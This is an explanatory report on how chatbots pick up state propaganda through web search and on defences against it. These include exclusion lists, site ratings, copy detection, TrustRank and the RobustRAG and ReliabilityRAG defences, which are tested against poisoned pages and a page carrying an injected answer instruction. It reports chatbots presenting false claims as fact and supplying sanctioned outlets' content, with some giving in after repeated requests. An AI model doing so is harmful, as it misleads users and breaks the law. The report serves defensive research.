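In July 2026 the Russian defence ministry announced that its troops had "liberated" Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. GDI says this never happened. Russian state media carried the announcement and mainstream outlets did not, so a search would mostly have returned the Russian version.

When the researchers asked whether Russia had taken the village, Claude attributed the claim to the ministry. It added that every report it had found came from the state outlets Sputnik and TASS, both citing the ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the same question eight times in four different ways, so a user who asks once can't know which kind of answer they have received. Some answers stated the capture as fact, some attributed it to the ministry without comment, some added a warning, and some found no evidence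 for it.

Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| All answers that presented the claim as true | about 20% | about 34% |

The last row, the product of the first two, is the best measure of harm. The 70% includes answers like Claude's on Volnoye, which repeated the claim in order to question it.

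These rates are probably much higher than an ordinary user would encounter, because GDI built its questions from known data voids. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that broader questions produced no Pravda links. The sample may also be smaller than it looks. If the researchers asked every question eight times, as they did with Volnoye, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions.

Another test puts Claude ahead of Mistral. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a benchmark in which the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on 14 propaganda narratives. Claude models took the top places and Mistral's finished in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers, which is a reason for some caution, although disinformation experts had validated its grading.

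### A list of 191 sites

Without GDI's exclusion list of 191 sites, at least one of those sites appeared in Claude's search results for 30 of 34 answers. With the list, this happened for one of 34 matching answers. But 10 answers in one set and 13 in the other agreed with the claim, and GDI considers these numbers too small to show a difference. A test this small could have missed a real fall in agreement of ten percentage points, so it doesn't prove that the list was useless.

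The researchers had to read Claude's answers to work out what it had relied on. A company that counted only hostile sites in the results would have judged the list a success. Counting links in the answers would also have been unreliable, because Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

Mistral's results give another reason to doubt that removing a few well-known outlets is enough. The researchers never saw Mistral read TASS, RT or Sputnik, but it repeated the claims as often as Claude, which did read those outlets, and it presented the claims as true more often. This is only suggestive because the two models differ in many other ways.

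### How a claim outlives its source

The simplest explanation is that somebody else has copied the claim, as with the RT article that ChatGPT cited from an Azerbaijani site. Lawfare cites names, such as the superyacht "My Legacy", that are now associated online with false stories about Zelensky's wealth. A search for such a name can find the story on any site that has repeated it, including sites with no connection to the operation.

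Excluding state media also doesn't keep out claims by the authorities they quote. Mistral cited the defence ministry as its source for Volnoye, and any news site can accurately report what the ministry said. If a model then drops the words "according to the ministry", it turns an accurate report into a false statement, even if it used no sites on the exclusion list.

The model may also have learned the claim in training, and DFRLab notes that blocking a domain can't undo that. In Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, a set of audits from September 2026, Qwen3.7 Plus made an error without searching the web, so no exclusion list could have helped. It confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian.

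A list can even remove evidence that a careful model needs. Claude warned about Volnoye because it could see that all the reports came from Russian state media. If the list had hidden those reports, Claude might have found only a secondhand version whose origin was harder to trace. It might also have found nothing, and would then have had to interpret the absence of reports. One of Mistral's better answers did this well, noting that the Institute for the Study of War, an American group that tracks the front line, did not mention Volnoye among recently captured settlements. If a source would normally report an event and doesn't, that is some evidence that the event didn't happen.

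An exclusion list works better when good reporting is available to replace what it removes. Many reputable sites block AI crawlers, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, also points to prominent Western publications that charge for access, while state media are free. It argues that models therefore often send users to state media. Excluding state media doesn't give models access to the blocked or paywalled sites, so on some topics a model may have few sources left.

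### How raters score a news site

GDI's list was meant to cover only sites attributed to hostile states. Other raters judge news sites more generally. NewsGuard, whose chatbot audits were discussed earlier, has journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. A site gets all the points for a criterion or none. It earns the most, 22 points, for not repeatedly publishing false or seriously misleading content, and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. Other criteria cover corrections, headlines and the separation of news from opinion. Four disclosure criteria, such as naming the owner and labelling advertisements, total 25 points.

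A site's total score doesn't show which of these criteria it failed. A site that failed only the 22-point test would score 78, the same as one that published accurate news but lost 22 points for several lesser faults. The first site is much more dangerous for a chatbot that has to assess whether a claim is true. A developer would do better to use the scores for individual criteria than the total.

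Raters largely agree about which news sites are better. Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings in *High Level of Correspondence across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets* and found that they generally correlated highly. They combined the ratings into one set covering 11,520 domains, using statistical estimates where a rater had not assessed a site. This agreement makes it unlikely that the scores reflect one company's whim, but the raters could still share a bias, and those who read one another's work are not fully independent.

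Language models can also produce ratings at almost no cost. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025), Yang and Menczer had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate news outlets. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put outlets in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.79 between models but only 0.50 between models and human experts. A developer who finds that several models agree could therefore be too confident in their ratings.

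The larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information, while the smaller ones made more mistakes. Declining is sensible, but it leaves obscure sites unrated, and human raters are likely to have missed those too. All the models favoured liberal American outlets in their default settings. Schuster and colleagues found that a model that rates a source highly won't necessarily favour it when two sources conflict.

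### New, captured and unrated sites

A rater can assess a site only after somebody has noticed it, and Doppelganger's operators could replace a blocked address for a few euros. Software can find some copies faster by comparing their designs and text with those of known sites. Another approach is to list the sites a chatbot may use. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that Ukrainian civil society groups publish such "white lists" of accurate media, while government bodies list outlets with clear ties to the Kremlin. A chatbot limited to a white list would not draw on a cloned newspaper, even before anyone had identified it as a clone.

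But blocking every unrated site would also exclude honest ones. If a search finds 1,000 unrated sites and 20 are hostile, blocking them all would exclude 980 harmless sites. Many would be small local papers or publications in languages that raters don't read, and a chatbot might then rely on national or foreign media for news about a town that its own newspaper covers best. Treating unrated sites as average avoids this, but gives a new fake newspaper the same initial score as an unrated real one.

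The gaps matter because hostile sources are often more common outside English. In Policy Genome's audits, Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the 98 matching answers in English. These results don't show that the models read the pages, but the difference between languages is consistent with NATO's Latvian audit. The site bb.lv was hard to classify in that audit, which shows why raters need local knowledge.

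Ratings can also mislead when an adversary captures an outlet that already has a good score. Frequent reviews can catch a change of owner or a slow political takeover, but not a break-in like Ghostwriter's that lasts an afternoon. A high rating should therefore be a reason to take an article seriously, but a surprising claim in it should still need support from other sources.

### Political bias and the raters' interests

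The usual political objection is that raters mark down conservative outlets for their opinions. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and public, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low scores, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. Complaints from both sides don't settle whether the scores are fair. A lower average for conservative sites wouldn't settle it either, because sites may differ in how often they publish falsehoods. A better test would be to have people score articles against the same criteria without knowing which outlet published them.

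Raters also benefit when people use ratings. NewsGuard audits chatbots for false claims and sells data to companies that want to avoid them. After a webinar it held in December 2025, it announced in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025) that the filters could "completely" detox affected models. GDI has an interest too, since it has supplied exclusion lists to advertising companies, but it reported that its own list produced no clear change in agreement. This finding is more believable because it goes against GDI's interest, and it is a reason to doubt NewsGuard's claim for any filter that works only by removing sites.

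#### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The charge of bias has led to a legal dispute in the United States. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025, when Ferguson was its chairman, the FTC demanded records of the company's ratings, methods and communications. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, asked the agency in January 2026 to withdraw the demand, and sued in February. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the FTC accuses the company of trying to suppress conservative speech, and NewsGuard accuses the government of vindictiveness.

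The lawsuit also concerns a condition that the FTC placed on the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic in September 2025. The condition effectively stops Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) says the FTC imposed it at the urging of Newsmax, a conservative media company that had long objected to its own low score. NewsGuard adds that other conservative outlets scored higher, which is relevant to the charge that it penalises outlets for being conservative.

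In March the FTC refused to withdraw its demand and denied that it was retaliation. Its staff had already accepted that NewsGuard's documents satisfied all but five of the requests. In April the agency dropped the demand after settling with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. According to The Washington Times (2026), they agreed not to collude in using NewsGuard or other raters to decide where to buy advertisements. The terms still let an individual advertiser explicitly ask for such ratings. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the FTC also withdrew demands to GDI and to Media Matters, a liberal media-monitoring group.

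NewsGuard argued that the settlement cut it off from still more customers. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges questioned the company's lawyer about that harm at a hearing in October 2026. The appeal still appears to be pending.

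These orders apply to advertising groups, so they do not stop an AI company from using ratings. But an American developer may now see buying ratings as a political risk. A developer that relies on one rater could also lose its defence if that rater lost its income. Combining ratings from several raters or keeping its own list would be safer.

### Lists backed by law

Sanctions avoid the commercial problem because governments choose the outlets and publish the list. The EU banned RT and Sputnik in March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and has added others since. Science Feedback counted 18 entries as of July 2024, some covering an outlet and all its subsidiaries. In May 2024 the European Commission clarified that the ban also applies to making the listed outlets' content available to people in the EU through content-sharing platforms or search engines.

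Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom group, tested whether chatbots would get round the ban. In June and August 2026 it asked six of them for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) gives the results:

| Chatbot | Response |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Grok | Supplied the content |
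| Gemini, Mistral's Vibe | Resisted at first, then supplied it after repeated requests |
| Meta AI | Refused |

The three products that complied summarised articles and provided headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts, without consistently mentioning the sanctions. They sometimes did this even after reading web pages that said the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

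RSF takes Meta AI's refusal as proof that compliance is technically possible. That is right for requests that name RT, but recognising RT's text on an unfamiliar site is harder. The German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* describes how RT and Sputnik reach Europeans through identical copies of their websites at unblocked addresses and through substitute social media accounts. A chatbot that refuses every request for RT by name could still quote its articles from one of these copies or from the Pravda network.

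RSF's test measured access to banned content, so it is also weak evidence about deception. Somebody who asks for RT's latest headlines knows whose headlines they are getting, and may be a journalist or researcher with a good reason to ask. The greater danger is that a user asks an ordinary question and receives RT's account without being told it is RT's. The Latvian audit and GDI's test come closer to measuring that danger.

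RSF wants chatbots to stop supplying sanctioned material, while GDI doesn't object to a chatbot reading or citing a sanctioned site if the answer names the source, puts the claim in context and makes clear when no reputable outlet has confirmed it. RSF has asked the EU to investigate whether OpenAI is meeting its obligations to prevent systemic disinformation risks, and to start infringement proceedings against the others. OpenAI told RSF it took the findings seriously and would "look more closely" at them.

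Blocking is easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a listed address appears in an answer. Judging whether an answer gives enough context takes more work, and Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye show that one check wouldn't be enough. But GDI's approach addresses the claim itself, even when it comes from an unlisted site. Regulators can combine the two by banning sanctioned outlets from the results of ordinary searches but allowing an exception when users ask what such an outlet has published, as long as the answer identifies the outlet and its legal status.

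## Checking whether sources are independent

Ratings and exclusion lists cover each site separately, so they can't show that three unrated sites belong to the same person. Other defences compare sources, for example by checking whether they make the same mistakes or link to the same pages. Some of these methods are much older than chatbots, because people who combined databases or ran search engines had similar problems.

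### Shared mistakes

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a way to detect websites that copy one another, based on the idea that shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Two students who both answer an exam question correctly may simply have studied, but if they give the same odd wrong answer, one of them probably copied.

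Suppose two sites each get 80% of facts right when they work independently, and each fact has ten possible wrong values, all equally likely. If one site copies the other, it copies 80% of its values and finds the rest itself. For a single fact, the chances are:

| What the two sites give | If they are independent | If one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right value | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.64) = 0.768 | 1.2 |
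| Same wrong value | (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.004 | (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.004) = 0.1608 | 40.2 |
| Different values | 1 − 0.64 − 0.004 = 0.356 | 0.2 × 0.356 = 0.0712 | 0.2 |

Two independent sites are both wrong 4% of the time, but they give the same wrong value in only a tenth of those cases. A copier repeats the other site's error whenever it copies that fact. A shared error is therefore about 40 times more likely if one site copies the other than if the two are independent, while a shared correct value is only 1.2 times more likely. A disagreement is five times more likely if the sites are independent.

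These ratios multiply, as in the earlier example of copied news reports. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues assumed a 20% chance that any two sites were connected, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose two sites agree on eight facts out of ten.

If all eight shared values are right:

(1/4) × 1.2⁸ × 0.2² = 0.043, so the probability of copying is about 4%.

If six are right and two are wrong:

(1/4) × 1.2⁶ × 40.2² × 0.2² = 48, so the probability of copying is about 98%.

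A program that only measured how much the sites overlapped would treat the two cases alike.

The factor of 40 holds only if all wrong values are equally likely. If everyone who gets a fact wrong makes the same mistake, such as giving an outdated address, a shared error is only about four times more likely when one source copies another than when the sources are independent.

Detecting copying also requires knowing which values are wrong, which is what the software is meant to determine. The software therefore repeatedly estimates which sites are copying, counts the votes for each value with likely copies discounted, and uses the winning values to improve its estimate of who is copying. If three sites give the same value and each pair has a 40% chance of being connected, their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14 instead of 3.

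Detecting copying doesn't require certainty about the facts. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) treats a shared value as stronger evidence of copying the less likely it is to be true. According to *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a site has probably copied the facts it shares with another site if it is much more or much less accurate on those facts than on the rest of its facts.

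Dong and colleagues tested their method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer-science books. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. The most common author list was right for 71% of these books. Discounting likely copies raised this to 83%, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy and for similar lists raised it to 89%.

Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy in this test. A simple vote among the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for only 58% of the books. The ten were mostly large shops, and smaller ones apparently copied them without checking.

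Estimating each site's accuracy without checking for copying can also give worse results than a simple vote. This happened in one set of simulations, because sites that repeated one another's errors appeared to confirm them. The method did help with the bookshops, where it was right for 79% of the books.

### How an adversary can avoid detection

The researchers also simulated sites that worked together to plant a false value. These sites competed with 25 others, only five of which were independent.

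| What else the fake sites published | Fakes needed to plant one false value |
|---|---|
| Exact copies of one another's content | More than 1,000 |
| The same, with 20% of it varied at random | About 500 |
| The same, with 50% of it varied at random | 6 |
| Accurate content, with 20% of it varied | 4 |

Exact copies failed even in huge numbers, but fakes that varied half their content looked independent. Fakes with accurate content did even better, because they shared almost no errors and earned a good record. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) also notes that looking for shared mistakes doesn't work when sites copy from a good source. Dougan's fake local newspapers, which were filled with rewritten real news, might therefore have looked both accurate and independent.

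Frequent lying is harder to hide because each extra lie is another shared error. Planting five false values took more than 700 of the accurate fakes. The method is weakest against an adversary who behaves well for a long time and then tells one important lie.

This method is also difficult to apply to news because a new website may have only one article on a subject, whereas bookshops give hundreds of comparable facts. Software would first have to extract separate claims from the text and recognise when two differently worded claims mean the same thing. Language models could do much of that, but the method would still need enough claims to find a pattern.

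When software finds copies, it should probably merge them before the model reads them, because labelling them as reprints made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims too. Another option is to train the model to discount repetition, as Schuster and colleagues did.

### Trust that spreads through links

Search engines have long treated a link as a recommendation. PageRank, the method behind Google's early rankings, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. It also gives every page a small starting score, so someone with thousands of worthless pages can raise a page's rank by linking to it from all of them.

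Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, removed that free starting score. In their method, people vet a small number of pages, and only those pages start with any trust. The trust then spreads along links:

t(p) = 0.85 × [sum of t(q)/n(q)] + 0.15 × d(p)

Here t(p) is the trust of page p, and the sum covers every page q that links to it. Each of those pages divides its trust equally among the n(q) pages it links to. The last term, d(p), is the page's starting trust, which is an equal share of 1 for each vetted page and 0 for all others. The program repeats the calculation 20 times so that trust can travel through several links.

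Fake newspapers that link only to one another get no trust from this formula, however many there are. They need a link from a page that already has some. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

In the paper's example of a web with seven pages, people have vetted two of the pages. One of these has a final score of 0.15 and links only to a bad page, which receives 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13. That is more than one of the good pages gets (0.12), and another good page scores zero because nothing links to it.

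The researchers then tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had crawled. They examined 1,250 candidates and chose 178 as starting points, each controlled by an identifiable body such as a government, university or company. In a sample of other sites, the top quarter by TrustRank contained almost no spam, while nearly 20% of PageRank's second-highest group was spam. One of the researchers judged the sample himself, which could have biased the results. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so the method could not tell which of those were good.

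#### One captured site

The formula also shows how much one captured site could raise another page's score. Each of the 178 vetted sites has a score of at least 0.15 ÷ 178, or 0.00084, while the average across 31 million sites is at most 0.000000032. If attackers captured a vetted site with 1,000 links and pointed one of them at their own page, that page would receive about 22 times the average score. If they removed the other 999 links, it would receive about 22,000 times the average.

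Choosing sites with an identifiable owner makes gradual decay less likely but doesn't prevent a break-in like Ghostwriter's. People can also obtain links without taking over a site. Gyöngyi and colleagues mention spammers who post links on unmoderated message boards, and others who copy useful material onto a site so that people will link to it. Harmless local news on the Pravda network's older sites attracted Wikipedia links in a similar way, whether or not the operators intended it.

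#### Newer ratings from links

Researchers now combine links with other evidence. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Common Crawl's archive to map between 45 and 51 million domains a month and about a billion links between them. They trained models to predict Lin and colleagues' combined expert ratings of 11,520 news sites. The average error fell from 0.162 to 0.107, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the models used links, page text and changes over time.

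A model trained to predict experts' ratings could provisionally rate many sites that no person has assessed. But it will also learn any bias the experts share, and an average error of 11 points out of 100 is large enough to confuse a mediocre site with a fairly good one.

Kondrup and colleagues also trained a model to sort domains into credible and not credible, which raised accuracy from 56% to 85%. The starting accuracy was barely better than always choosing the more common label, which would have been right 53% of the time. About 98% of the 662,575 labelled domains came from collections made for studying phishing, in which a site imitates a bank or shop to steal passwords. Fewer than 1% came from lists concerned with misinformation, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would identify propaganda.

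Like links, sharing patterns can reveal useful connections between sites. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) looked at which news sites people shared in the same chats on Telegram, a messaging app. Sites tended to appear alongside others of similar reliability, but the correlation was only 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no pattern. That is enough to help a rating that also uses other evidence, but far too weak to judge a site unreliable just because people share it alongside unreliable sites.

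### Limiting what a few pages can do

A chatbot normally reads all its search results together, so one false page can affect how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question once for each page, seeing only that page. A program then combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a vote. Suppose an attacker has replaced one of ten pages. If six of the nine genuine pages support one answer and two support another, the fake page can only reduce the lead from four votes to three. The attacker can't change the winner if the winning answer's lead among the genuine pages is larger than the number of fakes. This holds whatever the fakes contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

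Voting is harder when answers are free text, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords. Another version combines the predicted probabilities for each next word.

With one bad page in ten, Xiang and colleagues' defence, RobustRAG, could guarantee a correct answer to about 70% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer ones. This is the worst case, and the defence usually did better. On short-answer questions, a page of false statements made undefended models give the attacker's answer 37% to 80% of the time, and RobustRAG reduced this to 3% to 15%. With five bad pages in ten, RobustRAG could not guarantee any correct answers.

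The experiments used small or old models, such as Llama 2. RobustRAG answered fewer ordinary questions correctly in some tests. It suits questions a single page can answer, and it helped only somewhat against the adaptive attacks Wang and colleagues tested.

#### Finding pages that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but replaces the vote. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The program then finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the chatbot reads only those pages.

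If two groups are equally large, the program chooses the one with higher-ranked pages. In the paper's example, the fourth and fifth of five search results are fake, but the model that checks for contradictions misses some. Pages 1, 2 and 3 form one consistent group and pages 1, 2 and 5 another. The program chooses the first group, which contains no fakes.

If the contradiction checks were perfect, this method would exclude every fake as long as fewer than half the pages were bad. For imperfect checks, Shen and colleagues proved that the chance of including a fake shrinks rapidly towards zero as the number of pages grows, provided that at most a fifth of the pages are bad and the checks make few enough errors. The proof assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, which may not hold if an adversary writes every fake to exploit the same weakness.

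They tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions about current events, with one page of false statements among ten:

| Method | Correct with no attack | Correct with the fake ranked first | Correct with the fake ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack. When the fake came first, the two defences differed by three points, which could easily be chance with so few questions.

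The preference for high-ranked pages is also a weakness. A version of the method for longer lists reads random samples weighted towards the top results. In a test with a different kind of attack, the fake page contained an instruction to give a certain answer. The attack succeeded about 22% of the time when the fake page ranked first out of 50 and 1% of the time when it ranked last. An article on a captured newspaper's site would probably rank well, so it would benefit from this preference.

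#### Counting pages, not owners

Both guarantees assume a limit on the number of bad pages, but neither method checks who controls the pages. Three pages from one adversary get three votes in RobustRAG, and in ReliabilityRAG they form a group of three that agree. The methods can't recognise a false consensus. They work because an adversary usually controls only a small part of the results.

That assumption is less safe than "one page in ten" suggests, since many genuine pages don't help. In three sets of questions, Shen and colleagues found that only 19% to 31% of the retrieved documents contained the right answer word for word, which would be about two or three pages in ten. Three fakes, the number in SearchGEO's false-consensus test, could equal or outnumber them.

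In a data void, the false pages may be the majority from the start. For GDI's question about Volnoye, the largest group of consistent pages would probably have been the false one. A method that follows the majority can also suppress an accurate report that contradicts earlier coverage. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some questions have several valid answers and suggest that a future version could present more than one group's view.

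Advertising claims are another difficulty. A page that recommends an invented diabetes supplement doesn't necessarily contradict one that recommends exercise, so the program might keep both. Shen and colleagues argue that a page written to force a particular answer should disagree with the genuine pages. Such disagreement is more likely when a question has one right answer, such as who won an election, than when someone asks for recommendations.

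### What fact-checkers do

Professional fact-checkers investigate a source by leaving its page. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford described this habit in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), after watching ten historians, ten fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students judge unfamiliar websites.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small conservative group that had split from it. Both had professional-looking sites. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, while the historians often hesitated and most of the students preferred the College.

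The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study its design, references and description of itself, all of which its owner controls. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to look up who was behind the site, which Wineburg and McGrew called lateral reading. The study was small, but the experts it compared were all used to judging evidence, and the fact-checkers did better while reading less of each site.

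Checking what other sources say about a source would also expose many of the operations described earlier, including the Foundation to Battle Injustice and the dissolved Canadian think tank. It helps much less with a hacked newspaper, because other sources will correctly say the newspaper is real. In that case, readers need to look up the story instead.

An adversary can also supply the outside opinions that a reader would use to check a site. In SearchGEO's citation chain, a model that looked for other views could have found more fake sources. Lateral reading works only if the reader reaches sources that the first site's owner doesn't control.

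AI agents can search quickly enough to do this for every important claim, but searching more doesn't necessarily improve the checking, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in SearchGEO showed. A model that runs many searches may be investigating a publisher or just collecting more pages about a product. Claude's answer about Volnoye was closer to what fact-checkers do because it traced the reports to their common source.

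### What a signature proves

Publishers can make some of this checking easier by attaching a signed record of where a file came from. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera, editing program or publisher can record who made a file and how they changed it, then sign the record with a secret key. The record includes a code calculated from the file's contents, so anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature and find out whether somebody has altered the file since.

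A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed that exact version. If *Der Spiegel* had signed its articles, Doppelganger's operators could have copied its design but not produced a valid signature for their fakes. A chatbot could then have rejected the fakes without judging the web address or the writing.

A missing signature proves very little, because most web pages have none and many sites remove them from uploaded files. It would be useful evidence only if the publisher signed everything and AI systems had a record of that practice. An adversary can also obtain a valid key under another name, so software has to check who signed a file as well as whether the signature is valid.

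A signature also doesn't make a statement true. If a newspaper's publishing software signed every article automatically, Ghostwriter's hackers could have published their story about the Jewish cemetery with a genuine signature. The administrators of the Croatian Wikipedia could have honestly signed all their edits.

Signed records can sometimes reveal a shared origin, for example when two outlets publish edited versions of the same photograph. They can't show that two reporters relied on the same press release unless the reporters recorded that they used it. In Indian Chronicles, the politician, EP Today and ANI could each have put a valid signature on their own version of a story, and none of the signatures would have shown who controlled EP Today.
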